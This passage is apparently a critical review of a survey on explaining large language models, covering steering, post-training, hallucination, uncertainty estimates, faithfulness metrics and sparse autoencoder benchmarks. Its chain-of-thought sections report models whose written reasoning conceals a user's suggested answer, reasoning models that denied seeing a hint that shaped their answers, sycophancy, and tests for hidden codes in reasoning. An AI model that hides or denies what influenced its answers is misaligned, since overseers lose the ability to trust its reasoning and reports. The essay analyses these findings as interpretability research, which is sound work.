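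Even with the improved vectors, steering left most outputs without the intended change. The success rate measures how many more outputs had the intended quality with steering than without it. The best rate for each concept ranged from 8% for the sentiment of tweets to 44% for Amazon reviews, and was 24% for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

Independent work suggests that the choice of method matters a great deal. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues state in the title of AxBench, their 2025 steering benchmark, that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Zhao and colleagues cite the same benchmark as evidence that directions from averages are more robust than directions from trained probes, as Marks and Tegmark also found. Steering is still predictable in some cases. The formula in *Belief Dynamics*, described in the previous section, closely predicted the combined effect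 of steering and examples. A developer can perhaps learn how one direction behaves in one model, but would have to test again for each new concept.

### Where a chat model's knowledge comes from

Zhao and colleagues first ask what training after pre-training contributes to chat models. They conclude that a model acquires its knowledge mainly in pre-training, that instruction tuning activates this knowledge, and that reinforcement learning can then bring the model closer to human values. Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores for its outputs instead of examples to imitate.

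The survey's main evidence comes from *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. According to the survey, the performance of the resulting model, also called LIMA, was "comparable to GPT-4". People compared responses to 300 prompts and rated LIMA's as equal or better in 43% of cases, but preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. LIMA was equal or better in 46% of cases against Anthropic's Claude and 58% against Google's Bard. This is impressive for so little training, but "comparable" is too generous, particularly as the 43% includes ties.

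The result does support part of the survey's conclusion. The 1,000 examples contained about 750,000 tokens, far too little text to teach a model most of what it needs to plan a trip or discuss history, so LIMA must have acquired nearly all of that knowledge earlier. Zhou and colleagues propose more generally that later training mostly teaches a model which style and format to use. LIMA cannot establish this. Even if a little training is enough to make knowledge usable, more training could still add knowledge. People's preferences are also an indirect measure of knowledge, since a response can be well organised and wrong.

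The survey also cites Gudibande and colleagues, who found that training a model to imitate a stronger one improved its style but not its factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. This finding describes a limit of imitation training. A 2023 study by Wu and colleagues comes closer to explaining how training changes a model, because it examined the models' internals. After instruction tuning, more neurons in the lower layers encoded relations between words, including instruction verbs, and the models were better at distinguishing instructions from their context. Flan-PaLM's greater reliance on familiar labels also shows that later training can change how a model uses its existing knowledge.

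None of this shows whether reinforcement learning can add abilities. LIMA didn't use it, and developers now apply it to mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, which differs from training a model to be polite or safe. Comparing a single score before and after training can't distinguish a new ability from an old one that has become more dependable. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. It would have an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 200 attempts, so training that raised the rate to 90% might only have made a rare success common. If the base model never succeeded in thousands of attempts, a new ability would be the more natural explanation. The survey's word "activates" fits the first case well, but its evidence doesn't rule out the second.

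### Why chat models hallucinate

The survey traces hallucination to the training data and to limits of the models. Some facts appear too rarely in the data for a model to learn them. Repetition in the data is another problem. Citing *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the survey reports that "only repeating 10% of the training data" reduced a model with 800 million parameters to the level of one with 400 million.

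This makes the repetition sound much milder than it was. Hernandez and colleagues repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that the copies made up 10% of all the text the model read. In a training run of 100 billion tokens, 100 million tokens would be repeated to fill 10 billion. That is different from showing the model a tenth of its data twice. The number of repetitions matters because a few or very many did little harm, while numbers in between did the most. This may be because the model could then memorise the repeated text but needed much of its capacity to do so.

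The study measured how well models predicted new text and how well they copied a passage they had just read, so it did not measure hallucination either. When repeated text made up 3% of the training tokens, the most harmful number of repetitions made models copy only as well as models a third of their size, while their general prediction worsened by the equivalent of at most a 15% reduction in size. Induction heads, which complete repeated sequences, deteriorated too. This partly explains why repetition harms a model, since the researchers changed the data and found damage to a mechanism. The survey itself made the further inference that this harm leads to false statements.

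The more recent *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) examines models that read their whole dataset several times. It confirms that repeated text helps less than fresh text, but describes a different pattern from earlier work. Repeated text continues to help, but the penalty compared with fresh text grows faster than the number of repetitions. The penalty is also steeper for larger models and smaller datasets.

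The survey's first remedy for hallucination is to make models larger. Larger models retain more information, and the survey cites PaLM as an example. But it also reports that scale and instruction tuning can increase sycophancy, and a larger model trained on the same limited data may be harmed more by repetition. The survey's other remedies, better fine-tuning data and synthetic examples that counter a specific fault, do not have these drawbacks.

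The survey lists four limits of the models: reliance on memorised sentences, a preference for words that often occur together, overconfidence, and the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". These are mostly descriptions of errors. They help to predict when a model will go wrong, but they don't identify what in the network causes the errors.

### Three ways to estimate uncertainty

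If developers can't prevent false answers, they can at least try to detect doubtful ones. The survey describes three methods.

The first way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. If eight of ten answers are the same, the estimated confidence is 80%. Researchers can vary the answers by adding randomness to the generation or misleading hints to the prompt. The method works with closed models, but a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time.

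The second method is to have the model state its confidence, either as a percentage or through more or less definite wording. This takes only one response, but the stated confidence is also generated text. The survey finds that models tend to be overconfident, which is a reason to check their stated confidence against their actual accuracy.

The third method estimates uncertainty from the probability that the model gave to each token it generated. If the tokens in a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. A longer answer will usually have a lower product even if each token is equally certain, so a fair comparison needs to adjust for length, for example by averaging. Many closed models don't provide these probabilities. The probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording, not just fact, since a model may split probability between two correct ways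 to begin a sentence.

All three methods describe how settled an answer is without explaining why. For example, Zou and colleagues asked a model to imagine being a student with a grade of D− who has secretly thrown out the teacher's gradebook and must now tell the teacher what the grade was. The model answered truthfully, but it gave D a probability of 39.8% and C a probability of 37.3%. The researchers took these close probabilities as a sign of potential dishonesty. They could equally reflect uncertainty about what a student in a story would say, and the probabilities alone cannot show which reading is right.

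## How does it say explanations should be judged when the true explanation is unknown?

Explanations are hard to check because nobody has a correct one to compare them with. Zhao and colleagues therefore review indirect tests. Plausibility tests compare an explanation with the reasons people give, while faithfulness tests change the input or the reasoning and record what happens to the model's output. They discuss explanations made of input words for fine-tuned models and explanations written in sentences for prompted models.

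### Scoring a selection of words

To measure plausibility, researchers ask people to mark the words that justify an answer. In one of the survey's examples, a model must name the country "established on July 4, 1776", and this phrase is the human rationale. A common score is intersection over union, the number of words in both selections divided by the number in either. If an explanation method picks four of the five words in the phrase and adds "country", it scores 4/6, or 0.67. A high score shows that the method chose the words a person would choose, but the model may have relied on different words to reach its answer.

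Two standard measures of faithfulness test this by deleting words:

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x∖r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

Here m(x)_j is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class j on the full input x, r is the rationale, and x∖r is the input without the rationale. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.30 without the rationale and 0.85 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so the classifier depended heavily on the rationale. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Despite its name, a lower sufficiency score is better, so this score means the rationale was almost enough by itself.

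A rationale can score low on comprehensiveness even when the model used the words in it. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful" and the rationale includes only "superb", deleting "superb" may barely change the prediction, because "wonderful" still supports it. Deletion can also produce text unlike anything in the training data, and the model may become less confident for that reason alone.

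Other measures count label changes. One of them, DFFOT, is the fraction of words that researchers must delete, starting with the most important, before the predicted label changes. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) compared DFFOT with sufficiency on four explanations of one prediction, for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked first by DFFOT and last by sufficiency. The explanation from a method that scores each word by deleting it ranked last by DFFOT and first by sufficiency. Integrated gradients ranked second and a saliency map third by both measures.

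Zhao and colleagues cite this conflict as evidence that the metrics are inconsistent, but leave out Chan and colleagues' attempt to find out which metrics work better. Chan and colleagues paired explanations from real methods with random word scores and counted how often each metric gave the real one the better score. On BERT, comprehensiveness did so in 76.7% of cases, sufficiency in 73.6% and DFFOT in 67.6%. A metric that checks only whether deleting the top word changes the label did so in 8.1%, mostly because deleting one word rarely changes the label, so the two explanations tie.

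These results give some reason to trust sufficiency over DFFOT when the two metrics disagree. The support is weak because even the best metric did not rate the real explanation as better than random numbers about a quarter of the time. The test also depends on the assumption that real methods are more faithful than chance, and one of those methods ranks words by deleting them, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures.

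### Predicting the model from its explanation

Deletion scores can't be applied to written explanations in the same way. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, that rule appears nowhere in the question, so there is no rationale to delete. The survey describes two alternative tests by Atanasova and colleagues. One inserts words that change the prediction and checks whether the new explanation mentions them. The other turns the explanation into a new input and checks whether the model makes the same prediction. Both can introduce new phrasing that affects the result.

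For prompted models, the survey turns to counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defines this as how well an explanation lets people predict the model's answers to related questions. For example, someone who reads in a model's explanation that all birds can fly should expect the model to say that penguins can fly. In a real case, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then said that pork belly would not be hard to find.

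The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and on a task of choosing the response people would prefer. Language models wrote ten related questions for each StrategyQA explanation. For each question, three people then judged whether the explanation implied an answer. Precision is the share of these implied answers that matched the model's own answers.

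On StrategyQA, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. Whether the model wrote its reasons before or after the answer made no clear difference. On the preference task, where GPT-4 replaced the human judges, precision was 85–93%. As a check, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the explanations mislead people. On StrategyQA, roughly one inference in five was wrong, a high rate for a yes-or-no task, but this doesn't show whether the explanations helped or hurt. Readers may predict many answers from general knowledge, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how well they did without an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) adds this comparison. A predictor sees the original question and the model's answer, predicts the model's answer to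 a new question, then predicts again with the explanation added. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar two-stage design with both people and language models as predictors.

The survey classifies this test as a measure of plausibility, which is hard to defend. Chen and colleagues define plausibility as people's preference for explanations that are factually correct and coherent, and they found almost no correlation between plausibility and precision (0.012, where 1 would be perfect). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so noisy ratings do not explain the result. Chen and colleagues also call simulatability a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person.

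That classification is better, though not perfect. A model's complete weights determine its behaviour exactly, but no reader could use them to predict an answer. An explanation such as "the model usually gives the answer found in an encyclopedia" might support good predictions while revealing little about how the model finds that answer. Simulatability is probably best treated as a separate measure of usefulness. It is closer to faithfulness than to plausibility, because predictions are checked against the model's behaviour.

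### Hidden influences on a chain of thought

The survey's main example of unfaithful reasoning is an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the correct option in every solved example was (A). Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* that accuracy with a chain of thought fell by 4.7 percentage points in that experiment and by 1.2 points in their own version. They used a different model, tasks and prompts, and warn against comparing the two figures directly.

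A second bias, the user suggesting a wrong answer, had a much larger effect. It lowered accuracy with a chain of thought by 21.3 points, and the researchers never saw the reasoning mention the suggestion. This result strengthens the case for unfaithfulness made by the (A) experiment.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues then tried to reduce such hidden influences by splitting questions up. To decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, a model can ask when each band formed and compare the dates. In one version, the model answers these subquestions in the same context as the original question. In the other, it answers each in a fresh context, where it cannot see the user's suggestion. The team tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 questions:

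| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, same context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change, examples always (A) | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |
| Accuracy change, wrong answer suggested | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

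Answering subquestions in separate contexts did best on every measure except accuracy, although the researchers attribute the 2.1-point gain to noise. When the subquestions were answered in the same context, the answers depended more on the reasoning than with an ordinary chain of thought, but the user's suggestion also affected them more. The researchers rescaled the measures, averaged them and judged this method more faithful than a chain of thought. A different weighting could reverse that ranking. Zhao and colleagues report improvement on "several metrics", which is true but omits that the measures conflicted for this method.

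Separate contexts keep the suggestion away from most of the reasoning, which leaves less hidden influence to disclose. So the smaller drops in accuracy also don't mean that the model became more likely to disclose such influence.

### Are smaller models more faithful?

The survey also reports that smaller models tend to give more faithful explanations, citing *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Lanham and colleagues measured how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short at each sentence, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue, and recorded whether the answer changed.

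In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning. How much a chat model with 175 billion parameters depended on its reasoning varied widely across eight multiple-choice tasks. The chain of thought changed the answer in over 60% of cases on algebra problems, but in under 10% on three sets of science questions.

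The researchers also tested whether the model used the extra text in hidden ways. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no reasoning, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against the phrasing containing a hidden code.

To compare model sizes, Lanham and colleagues recorded only how often a model's answer differed with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six tasks, it also changed its answer more often than smaller models, which gained little or no accuracy from reasoning. Dependence on the chain of thought was therefore greatest at an intermediate size on those six tasks. On addition problems, dependence fell steadily as models grew and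 was lower for easier sums.

Lanham and colleagues describe these results in terms of faithfulness, but whether an answer depends on the written reasoning is separate from whether that reasoning fully discloses what led to the answer. A large model may be able to answer a science question immediately and still write out the considerations that led to its answer. Deleting the text would not change the answer, though the text could be accurate. A user's suggestion may also lead a model to write a one-sided argument that doesn't mention the suggestion, and the model may then rely on that argument for its answer. Wei and colleagues, who developed AttriCoT, describe the finding more carefully, as evidence that larger models may rely less on their stated reasoning.

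### Two remedies for missing ground truth

Zhao and colleagues list the lack of ground-truth explanations first among the field's research challenges. No benchmark gives the correct explanation of what an individual component of a language model does. Without one, developers can't design explanation methods to match a known answer, evaluators can't measure how close a method comes to it, and users can't tell which method to trust. The chain-of-thought studies have the same problem. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that without ground truth they can't say how much weight each of their tests deserves, which also makes averaging conflicting scores hard to justify.

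The survey suggests human evaluation and synthetic datasets as possible solutions. Suggesting human evaluation seems to contradict the survey's earlier advice that evaluation of faithfulness should avoid human involvement. That advice cites Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which argues that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, because anyone who understood the reasoning would not need the explanation.

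They also reject users' success at a task as evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights misrepresent what the model did.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to people judging the quality of explanations, not to all human involvement. They describe a test in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, and they class it as a measure of how well an explanation reproduces the model's decisions. The predictions are checked against the model's actual output. This kind of human evaluation is compatible with the survey's advice, but asking people which explanation sounds right is not.

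Prediction tests still need a comparison without explanations, since people also use their own knowledge to make predictions. They also need clear instructions. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agreement between people on StrategyQA was only 0.504, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well, at 0.486. Using a language model can therefore reduce the cost of such tests, but it may also share their disagreements.

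Synthetic datasets provide ground truth about a model only if researchers control or know what influences the model. An expert's correct solution to a mathematics problem does not show how the model reached its answer. Bastings and colleagues (2022) tested whether word scores gave high ranks to shortcuts that a model had learned, such as words that give away the label. The survey describes this work but does not connect it to synthetic datasets. The biased prompts used by Turpin and colleagues work in a similar way. Since the researchers introduced the bias, they know one cause of the answers, though not the whole process.

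### Hints and reasoning models

Later researchers have applied this approach to models trained to reason at length. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Chen and others in which such models denied seeing a hint in the question even though it had affected their answers. A denial is worse than an omission because it gives the reader false information about a known influence.

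Researchers disagree about whether omission alone makes reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. In cases that a hint test has marked unfaithful, it replaces the whole chain of thought with a single ellipsis and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. It uses one ellipsis because Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that non-repeating filler text gives more reliable measurements. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* but keeps the opposing claim as its title.

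One test measures whether the model discloses what influenced its answer, and the other measures whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning. The survey's claim about model size confuses the two. Suppose a hint points to option B, and the model argues for B without mentioning the hint. If it would choose C without the argument, the ellipsis test counts the reasoning as faithful, even though the reader doesn't learn why the model argued for B. Passing this test is evidence that the argument affected the answer, but it does not refute the finding that the argument was incomplete.

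### Testing the tests on known features

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which Zhao co-wrote, names the lack of ground-truth labels as the main difficulty in evaluating sparse autoencoders and divides the available measures into two groups. Structural measures check whether an autoencoder does what it was trained to do, which is to reconstruct activations accurately from few active features. Functional measures check whether the features are interpretable and remain useful on new data.

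An autoencoder can do well on structural measures even if its features don't correspond to anything a person would recognise, so functional measures matter more for explanation. Some functional measures test the written description of a feature. An input-based test generates text that fits the description and checks whether the feature becomes active. An output-based test changes the feature's activity and checks whether the model's text changes as the description would suggest, which gives causal evidence, as steering does. A description could pass one test and fail the other.

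*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of benchmarks for autoencoders, includes many of these measures. It warns that tests using labelled concepts cover only a small part of what a model represents, and that the scores can't meaningfully be combined into one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found more serious problems with two measures that the 2025 survey includes. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features most important for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms recognition of that class more than recognition of others. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers delete the related features.

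Chanin ran each measure five times on the same autoencoder. With 50 features deleted, targeted probe perturbation averaged 0.094, but two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single comparison to reliably tell them apart. With 500 features deleted, scores on both measures got worse as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

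Chanin tested the measures by training 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. A good measure should give higher scores to the autoencoders that recover more of these features, but spurious correlation removal gave them lower scores when many features were deleted. The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept. This version used 113 datasets, compared with five in the original, but it still separated similar autoencoders poorly.

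This is a workable form of the survey's synthetic remedy, because the researcher built the data from features he already knew. However, the artificial activations are sums of a small number of active features, a structure that sparse autoencoders assume but real language models may not follow. The data also contain no language, so Chanin could not use them to check automated scoring of written feature descriptions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) identifies a separate problem with that scoring. If a network with random weights can score as well as a trained one, a good score is weak evidence that a description explains anything the model has learned.
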